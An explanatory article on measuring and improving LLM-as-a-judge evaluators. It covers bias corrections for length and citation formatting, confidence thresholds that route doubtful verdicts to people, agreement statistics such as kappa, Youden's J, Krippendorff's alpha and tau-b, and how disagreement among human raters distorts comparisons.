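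The correction did much better on LLMBar, a set of human-labelled pairs that includes some designed to make the worse answer look attractive. In one such subset, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human labels favoured it 13% of the time. Allowing for length and formatting raised agreement with the labels there from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, agreement barely changed (94% to 93%). Xu and colleagues fitted the LLMBar correction to human labels, which supplied information that the version that failed on SummEval lacked. CallM also uses human labels to learn where the judge favours length more than the panel does, rather than assuming that length is worth nothing.

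Where labels are scarce, the company can use them just to decide whether to correct the verdicts. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With ten labels or more, they saw no harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each label count, although the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Even with 40 labels, the rule allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases where it would have helped. The company can also show the judge a terse and a padded version of the same content. The quality is then the same in both, so any preference between them measures the bias directly.

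Stronger judges may not need the correction. Xu and colleagues tested it on answers whose true quality they controlled, and it improved recovery of the best answers by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheap judges. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all the best answers without it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with it. But some of the stronger judges were tested on only one to three sets of answers, and the test covered only one kind of padding.

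### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

Other surface features can still bias strong models. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 picked the answer with citation-style formatting in 85.8% of comparisons between answers with the same content. Strict instructions to disregard such features all but eliminated wins for worse answers with citations, but also made the judges call ties where there was a real difference.

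The evidence comes from 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it every time. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79.0%, and nearly all the rest were ties. Under the strictest prompt, a stress test that required ties, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time. The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a developer who checked only that would not have seen that they often failed to choose the complete answer.

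These ties occur partly because the judges are following instructions. A judge told to put correctness first has some reason to declare a tie between two correct answers. But developers do write such instructions, and a tie gives a later correction no information about which answer is better. Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions with two calls to the model. One rewrites both answers as plain records, without citation formatting but with notes on how complete the evidence is, and the other compares the records. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons, at more than five times the cost. The rewriting call does some of the judging, since it has to note what support is missing.

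### Passing uncertain cases to people

The company can decline to use a doubtful verdict instead of correcting it. It sets a confidence threshold, accepts verdicts above it, and sends the rest to a person or a stronger judge. It uses the labelled set to decide how high the threshold has to be.

Jung and colleagues start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, and compute an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. They stop before that limit passes the target. If the company wants at most 10% disagreement, and wants the method to meet that target 90% of the time, then a threshold that accepts 100 labelled verdicts may let through at most five disagreements. The guarantee holds even if the judge is poor or its confidence is uninformative, but fewer of its verdicts are then accepted.

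To measure the judge's confidence better, they prompted it five times, each time with different past annotations as examples, and averaged the probabilities. They also chained three judges, from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo, and passed a case up only when the cheaper model was unsure. GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. With a target of 85% agreement and 500 labels, the chain gave a verdict on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever it reported at least 85% confidence met the target in 0.1% of the splits. The cases on which the chain gave no verdict were also harder for people, with annotators' agreement with the majority averaging 0.82 on those cases and 0.90 on the rest.

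*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that lets more verdicts through. The number of errors among the accepted verdicts in the labelled set must be at least one fewer than the target error rate multiplied by the number accepted. With a target of 10%, 100 accepted verdicts may include nine errors instead of five. The error rate then stays within the target on average over possible labelled sets, but a company with an unlucky set may exceed it. To measure confidence, SCOPE shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the resulting probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, which counts as unsure.

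With a target of 10% and 1,000 labels, the results for the weakest and the largest of four judges were:

| Judge | Dataset | Error, all verdicts | Share accepted | Error, accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | RewardBench | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |

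At a target of 5% on MT-Bench, the larger judge kept only 7% of its verdicts and the smaller one 2%.

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A new version of the assistant can violate this assumption. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers, and they still met their targets more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues warn that changes in prompts, or models that adapt to the judge, may weaken the guarantee.

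The promised rate is also an average over all accepted verdicts. In the table of short and long answers above, a threshold of 80% would accept all 1,000 verdicts, with an error rate of 20% overall but 35% among the long answers. When only some cases are accepted, they are the easier ones, so the company cannot judge its assistant by them alone.

Extra human labels may also help more where the judge's estimate of the panel's opinion is uncertain than where the panel itself disagrees. Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, by sending a tenth of the pairs for one more label. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain estimates removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing those with the most uncertainty of either kind removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far, which requires no model of uncertainty, removed 14.3.

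## How is an evaluator compared with human judges?

To choose between two judges, or to tell whether new criteria have helped, the company needs to measure how closely a judge's verdicts match the panel's. Several measures are in common use, and the choice of measure can change which judge scores better.

Suppose the panel accepts 120 of the 200 labelled answers. The judge accepts 108 of those 120 and 24 of the 80 that the panel rejects.

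| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Panel rejects | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

### Accept or reject

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which judge and panel give the same verdict, here (108 + 56)/200, or 82%. Some of that would happen by luck. The panel accepts 60% of answers and the judge accepts 66%. If both handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34, or 53.2%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judge gets from chance agreement (p_e) towards perfect agreement, given the observed agreement (p_o):

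κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.62.

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose a human panel labels 90 of 100 answers good and 10 bad. An evaluator that passes every answer agrees with the panel on 90 but catches none of the bad ones, and its kappa is 0. An evaluator that passes 85 good answers and 5 bad ones also agrees on 90, but it catches half of the bad answers, and its kappa is about 0.44.

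Kappa also changes with the mix of texts, even if the judge stays the same. The judge in the table accepts 90% of the answers that the panel accepts (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of those that the panel rejects (its specificity). If it kept those rates on a new labelled set where 90% of the answers were acceptable, the results would be:

| | 60% acceptable | 90% acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 82% | 88% |
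| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bad answers among those the judge accepts | 18% | 4% |

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It doesn't depend on the mix, because each part uses only the answers that the panel accepted or only those it rejected. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge that will compare systems. If x is the true share of acceptable answers, the judge accepts a share

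y = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x),

so a true difference between two systems shrinks by a factor of exactly J. If the new version of the assistant is really 10 points better, this judge will show an average gain of 6 points. That assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both versions. Where the rates differ, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found, even a corrected comparison can point the wrong way.

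Percentage agreement and J, the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged, can rank judges differently. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher agreement (90% to 85%), but judge A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by J selected the best judge for ranking five models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for percentage agreement.

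A higher J doesn't always make differences between models easier to detect, because false alarms add noise. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless responses, while judge B finds 40 with no false alarms. Collot and colleagues prefer A, which has a J of 0.225, compared with 0.20 for B. But when two models each break the rule about 20% of the time, the expected gap between their flag rates, divided by its standard error, is about 16% larger with B.

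J also gives equal weight to the two error rates, whereas a company that wants to stop bad answers before customers see them may care more about specificity. J takes the panel's labels as the truth, and if the judge's verdicts are taken as the truth instead, it becomes 0.64. Kappa stays the same because it treats both the judge and the panel as fallible raters. Collot and colleagues consider correcting for chance agreement irrelevant when the truth is known, which is reasonable for a well-defined safety rule but harder to defend for helpfulness.

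### Several raters and graded scores

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. For the 200 answers these are 0.18 and 0.467, which gives an alpha of 0.615, practically the same as kappa. Alpha can cope with missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can count a 1 against a 5 as worse than a 4 against a 5. Like kappa, it falls when nearly all the labels are alike. It also describes a whole group of raters, so an alpha for three people and a judge does not reveal whether the judge is the odd one out.

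When the judge gives scores, most studies report their correlation with the panel's scores. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when the two sets of scores are plotted against each other. Spearman's is the same calculation done on ranks instead of scores, so it depends on the order of the texts and not the spacing between them. Kendall's counts the pairs of texts that the judge puts in the panel's order (C) and the pairs it puts in the opposite order (D). If there are no ties, it is (C − D) divided by the number of pairs, so a judge that orders 80% of pairs the way the panel does gets 0.6. Spearman's gives more weight to a text ranked far from its place in the panel's order than to one that swaps with its neighbour, while Kendall's counts each reversed pair equally. Pearson's is sensitive to outliers. In an example from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster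 and Freitag, 2023), adding one extreme point to a noisy set of scores produced a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's was 0.82.

None of these correlations detects a judge that is uniformly too generous. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 use ten-item checklists to check short science answers constructed so that the correct verdicts were known. The judge's totals correlated 0.92 with the true totals, but it credited 10.4% of the items that were absent from the answers and missed only 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its errors favoured the answer.

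Zhu also tested reliability statistics that require no human labels. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A KR-20 of 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the set of answers being judged rather than the judge's reliability.

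### When scores tie

Two automatic evaluators can rank in opposite orders under Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. On SummEval, G-Eval scored higher than GPT-4 without criteria on Spearman's (0.514 to 0.493) but lower on Kendall's (0.418 to 0.443). Liu and colleagues attribute this to G-Eval averaging the scores from 20 calls. A single call returns a whole number, so many summaries tie, but averages such as 3.15 break most of the ties.

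A small example shows how breaking ties can have opposite effects. Suppose the panel ranks six summaries from A (worst) to F (best), and two judges score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Average of 20 calls | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Averaging breaks six ties, four of them correctly. The two mistakes only swap neighbours, which costs little under Spearman's. The Kendall figures use tau-b, the version in most statistical software:

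τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)),

where T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores and T_m the number tied only in the judge's. With one call, C is 9, D is 0 and T_m is 6. With the average, C is 13, D is 2 and there are no ties. Averaging raises C − D from 9 to 11, but the denominator grows faster, from 11.6 to 15. So a judge can lose on tau-b by attempting difficult pairs, even if it usually gets them right. Measured as the share of all 15 pairs in the right order, the averaging judge wins easily, with 87% against 60%.

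People's scores tie too, often because both texts are faultless. In one set of English–German translations from 2022, Deutsch and colleagues found that expert scores tied on 53% of pairs. A GPT-4 metric tied on about 70% and the trained metric COMET-22 on 1.3%, so the treatment of ties could easily decide which looked better. They illustrate the problem with six texts that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, with a single pair in the wrong order. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, giving different scores to the four texts that people scored equally. Tau-b is almost the same for both metrics (0.78 and 0.77). A version of tau that organisers of translation evaluations used for several years ignores human ties, so it gives the second metric a perfect 1.

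Deutsch and colleagues propose measuring the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly reports as tied, which gives 93% and 60% here. Metrics with finely graded scores would rarely report a tie, so a procedure called tie calibration treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy. Their measure also avoids a problem that arises when evaluations compute a correlation separately for the translations of each sentence and average the results, as they often do. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, that correlation is undefined and the sentence is dropped. Rounding one metric's scores into a few coarse levels raised its average correlation by a large margin, mainly by removing difficult sentences from the test.

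### Single texts and whole systems

A judge that is poor at comparing individual answers can still be good at comparing assistants. Suppose one assistant's answers are better than another's by 0.2 on a five-point scale, and the judge's score for any answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On a single question, the judge scores the better assistant higher only about 56% of the time. When scores are averaged over 500 questions, the random errors mostly cancel, and the judge scores the better assistant higher about 99.9% of the time. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as a bias toward one assistant's style.

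Researchers in machine translation have long measured separately how well a metric scores whole systems and how well it scores individual translations. The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a shared task in which teams submit metrics and the organisers compare their scores with human ones. If N systems each translate M passages, the system-level comparison uses the N systems' average scores. The segment-level comparison uses the scores of individual translations. For this, the organisers can pool all N × M translations, compare the N translations of each passage, or compare the M translations by each system. A metric that gives lower scores to difficult passages, but doesn't separate good and bad translations of the same passage, may do well when all the translations are pooled and badly within each passage.

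The human judgments have also changed. Raters ranked translations against one another until 2015, then scored them directly. From 2020, experts marked individual errors, and Deutsch and colleagues consider the resulting scores more reliable than the crowdworkers' direct scores they replaced.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration for segments and soft pairwise accuracy for systems. Soft pairwise accuracy compares how confidently the metric's scores and the human scores favour one system over another. LLM-based evaluators led at the system level, but the top segment-level places went to three older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference: YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF, which just counts shared sequences of characters. Lavie and colleagues call the segment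 result surprising and say it needs further analysis. It is still a reason not to choose an evaluator by its system-level record if the job is to check individual texts.

The current version of the task (WMT, 2026) includes a test closer to that job, in which evaluators must decide whether each passage is free of errors and so could be released without human review. The organisers score these decisions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data, which would be 0.62 for the judge with 82% agreement. In another part, evaluators give quality scores from 0 to 100, which the organisers compare with human scores for both segments and systems. The human scorers see three systems' translations at the same time and mark the errors in each translation before scoring it.

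### Could the judge replace a rater?

Whether 82% agreement is good depends on how often people agree with one another, which is called the human baseline. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test of whether an automatic evaluator matches the rest of a human panel about as well as one of the panel's members does.

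For the test, the company needs at least three raters to label the same randomly chosen texts, usually 50 to 100.

1. Leave out one rater. For each text, calculate how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely the absent rater matches them. For categories this is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label, and for scores it is the typical size of the difference.
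2. Find the share of texts on which the judge comes at least as close as the absent rater (ρ_f), and the share on which the absent rater comes at least as close as the judge (ρ_h). A tie counts towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
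4. Repeat for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests. The winning rate is the share of raters against whom the judge passes, and a rate of at least 0.5 means that the judge can stand in for a rater.

Suppose three experts label 100 answers. The judge is closer than the first expert to the other two on 10 answers, the first expert is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so ρ_f is 0.85 and ρ_h is 0.90. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05, so it is three standard errors below the allowance of 0.2, and the judge wins. With an allowance of 0.1, it would be only one standard error below, and the judge would not win. The judge can win even though the expert was closer more often, because a win means only that the judge is not much worse than the expert, given its price.

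Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Two of the models could not process images, so only four took part on the two image datasets. The results without examples in the prompt were:

| Dataset | Raters | ε | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX (how two words are related) | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen (emotional support from chatbots) | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
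| MT-Bench (which conversation is better) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing (climate articles) | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A (opinions in restaurant reviews) | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts (quality of prompts) | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S (star ratings of restaurants) | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
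| Lesion (images of skin lesions) | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram (descriptions of shapes) | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

Two judges passed on SummEval when the prompt included four labelled examples, but no method worked on MT-Bench, the dataset most like a comparison of chatbots. Whether a judge passes also depends heavily on ε. Nearly every judge that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all of them failed when it was below 0.05. With ε at 0.1, a judge that could pass typically needed 100 to 150 texts to do so, about twice as many as at 0.2.

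Calderon and colleagues recommend ranking judges by the average of ρ_f over all the raters, which doesn't depend on ε. A judge that always gave the panel's majority vote would score 1, the maximum. In most datasets this average ranks the same judge first as ordinary measures do, but on SummEval the top judge was Mistral 7B, whose Pearson correlation with the experts was only 0.12. For factual consistency, 89% of the experts' scores were 5s, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s, while the other judges gave them about 30% of the time. The average therefore rewards a judge that passes almost everything, much as percentage agreement does. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer labels in such cases.

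Having the same raters label every text is often impractical, since crowdworkers may label a few texts and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly resamples the texts, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one at random with the judge's. The judge passes if, in about 95% of these resamples, the swap lowers Krippendorff's alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − α). If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, it must fall by less than 0.04. The paper used 20 image, text, audio and video datasets, one of which had independent correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

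Newer models still fail often. With step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, and in 95 with the best prompt for each pairing. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. A pass also means little if the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2.

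## What if the human raters disagree with one another?

When two of three raters tick "acceptable", the company's file records "acceptable" and omits the third rater's opinion. Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even though the count left out pairs where everyone's preference was slight. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time.

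### Why votes split

Sometimes a rater is careless. If each of three raters ticks the wrong box on 10% of answers, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. A majority vote then discards mostly noise, although the company also loses its evidence of how often the raters make mistakes.

Unclear instructions also split votes. Suppose the form does not say whether an out-of-date price is a fault, and two raters let it pass while one does not. This is a question of company policy, but the majority label depends on who happened to read that answer, and three other raters might decide the other way. The pooled label does not show that the instructions need clarifying. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students coded texts for whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their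 agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from only about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases.

Raters will still disagree on some items however the instructions are rewritten, because more than one label is defensible. For example, one customer may want a short answer while another wants the details. A majority vote discards the minority's preference and the size of the majority, so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. Taking the median score also hides disagreement, since 1, 3, 5 and 3, 3, 3 both have a median of 3.

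Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
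| Errors in an answer, which raters may miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are differences in what people want. A reward model trained as if they were noise can favor one answer almost as strongly when raters are split as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled HelpSteer2 labels, which use a five-point scale. Where the raters agreed on the better answer, the model scored it 1.57 points higher on average. Where some raters clearly preferred one answer and some the other, the gap was still 1.34.

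### Sorting texts by how far people agree

Texts that raters disagree on also distort the measurement of automatic judges. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted texts by the share of raters who chose the most common label, then measured agreement within each group. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For this dataset, they used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

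| Sentence pairs | Share | People with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge contradicted the panel on 11% of the pairs where all five people agreed, which are the cases where its errors are easiest to establish. Its results on the disputed pairs offset those errors, so the top row alone makes the judge look as good as a person. Mistral Large 2 showed the same pattern when scoring coherence on SummEval. Its alpha with the experts' median was 0.49 overall, close to the experts' 0.55 with one another. On the summaries that split the experts most, the judge's alpha was 0.55 and the experts' was 0.19. On the summaries where the experts were unanimous, the judge's alpha was only 0.35.

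Disagreement among human raters can make even an automatic judge that guesses at random look good. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin toss will always match one of them. In simulations by Elangovan and colleagues, a random labeller appeared to match people better than they matched one another when people disagreed about enough of the texts.

They also propose a measure that keeps all the raters' scores. It groups texts by their median human score and compares the distribution of all human scores in each group with the distribution of the judge's scores:

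JS_b = Σ_r (n_r / n) · JS(P_r, Q_r),

where n_r of the n texts have median r, P_r and Q_r are the human and machine distributions for those texts, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Plotting the groups revealed that Mistral never gave a 1 for coherence and hardly ever gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median human score of 5. The weakness is that differences on individual texts can cancel within a group, so a judge could give the right mix of scores to the wrong summaries.

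### A fair human baseline

The human and judge results in the table above are not directly comparable. The table measures people against other individuals but the judge against a pooled label, which is an easier target because pooling removes some of the noise.

A simple model gives the size of this advantage. Suppose each rater's score is the text's quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally. Two raters' scores then correlate 0.50. Now add a judge that is exactly as noisy as a rater. Its correlation with the average of six raters is

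1 / √(2 × (1 + 1/6)) ≈ 0.65.

The judge is no better than any of the human raters, although its score of 0.65 appears higher than their 0.50. The fair comparison measures one rater against the average of the other five, which also gives 0.65.

He, Shan and colleagues applied this matched baseline to three software engineering benchmarks in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). The first has 1,163 code summaries with three human scores each, the second has 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why) with six scores each, and the third has 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. In the original studies, the best judges were GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and, among the models available through an API, Mistral Large for readability. He, Shan and colleagues reanalysed those judges' scores and ran three newer models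 with the same prompts. All figures are alphas, and the last four columns compare judges with the pooled label.

| Quality judged | People with one another | One person with the rest | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
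| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
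| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges score higher than people's agreement with one another on two of the nine rows, the reasons in commit messages and readability. They score below the matched baseline on all nine, although the gap for readability could be chance. None of the newer models beats the original judge on more than four rows. Their poor results on conciseness may partly reflect a different standard, since alpha penalises a judge that is uniformly harsher than the panel even if it ranks the texts well. Nobody tuned the prompts for the newer models, so they might do better with fitted criteria.

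Two multi-agent LLM systems, both running on GPT-5.4-mini, also did not consistently improve on the matched baseline. They did best on readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46 against the baseline's 0.40, but scored below the baseline on most other qualities.

### When selecting disputed texts favours the judge

Even with a matched baseline, the comparison is still unfair on disputed texts. Some texts are in the disputed group only because a rater made a mistake. Selecting texts on which the raters' scores were far apart lowers those raters' measured agreement. The judge's scores weren't used in the selection, so it doesn't affect them in the same way.

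He and colleagues checked for this effect by using different raters to select the texts and to provide the baseline. They split the six raters of the commit messages into two groups of three. One group's scores determined which messages counted as disputed, and the other group's scores supplied both the labels and the human baseline. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the selecting group.

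For disputed explanations of why a change was made, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label (alpha 0.63) more than the raters agreed with one another (0.40). Comparing each rater with the rest of the panel raised the human figure to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 could be due to chance. With separate groups of raters, the lead was 0.03. When GPT-4 was compared with individual raters, without pooling, it still had a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07. The controls therefore removed most, but not all, of GPT-4's apparent advantage on these messages.

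The code summaries had only three raters each, too few to split, so He and colleagues had one rater play the judge and counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed. On disputed summaries, this human judge beat the human baseline for content by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, measured on the same summaries against the same two raters, beat it by 0.26 and 0.30. An ordinary rater can therefore appear superhuman under this procedure, and by a larger margin than the model did.

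Selecting texts on which the raters were unanimous also inflates the human baseline, because those raters then have an alpha of exactly 1. When He and colleagues left one rater out of the sorting, that rater's alpha with the others on the undisputed commit messages was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly below both. So the gap that Elangovan and colleagues found on unanimous texts probably overstates how much worse judges do than people, but judges still do worse.

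For anyone who needs a single score, He and colleagues offer one that gives disputed texts less weight. For text i, let H_i be the average distance between two people's scores, J_i the average distance between the judge's score and a person's, and R_i the distance expected from a random scorer that uses each score as often as people do. Then

HCA = Σ w_i (R_i − J_i) / Σ w_i (R_i − H_i), with w_i = max(0, R_i − H_i).

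The score is about 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a typical person. For explaining why a change was made in commit messages, GPT-4 scores 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.76. For describing what changed, GPT-4 scores 0.75 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.79. The disputed half of the messages has only 17% of the weight in the score for explaining why, so that score contains little information about how a judge behaves on disputed texts. He and colleagues advise keeping people in charge of those texts.

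### Letting raters mark every acceptable label

A single rater may also find two labels reasonable, as in the warranty example at the start. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Under forced choice, the rater must still pick one label. With a response set, the rater instead marks every label that could reasonably apply.

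Forced choice loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 40 of 100 raters tick "acceptable" and 60 tick "unacceptable". Perhaps 40 are sure the answer is acceptable and 60 are sure it is not, or perhaps all 100 think either label would do and 60 happened to tick "unacceptable". The recorded labels are the same in both cases, but the share of raters who could accept the answer is 40% in the first and 100% in the second.

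Forcing raters to choose one label when either is defensible can make a worse judge look better. Suppose a panel rates 100 answers, finds 30 of them defensible either way, and marks those 30 "unacceptable" when forced to choose. Judge A matches the panel on the 70 clear answers and finds the same 30 doubtful, but marks doubtful answers "acceptable". Judge B gets 15 of the clear answers wrong but, like the panel, marks the doubtful ones "unacceptable". Judge B therefore agrees with 85 of the panel's labels, and Judge A with only 70.

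| | Match under forced choice | Match when marking all reasonable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 100% |
| Judge B | 85% | 85% |

The company would choose B, although A differs from the panel only in how it breaks ties. The company could easily have changed that with a rule for doubtful cases.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. They chose a judge by the usual forced-choice measures, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a quality was. That judge performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. In a toxicity example from the preprint, which compared eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

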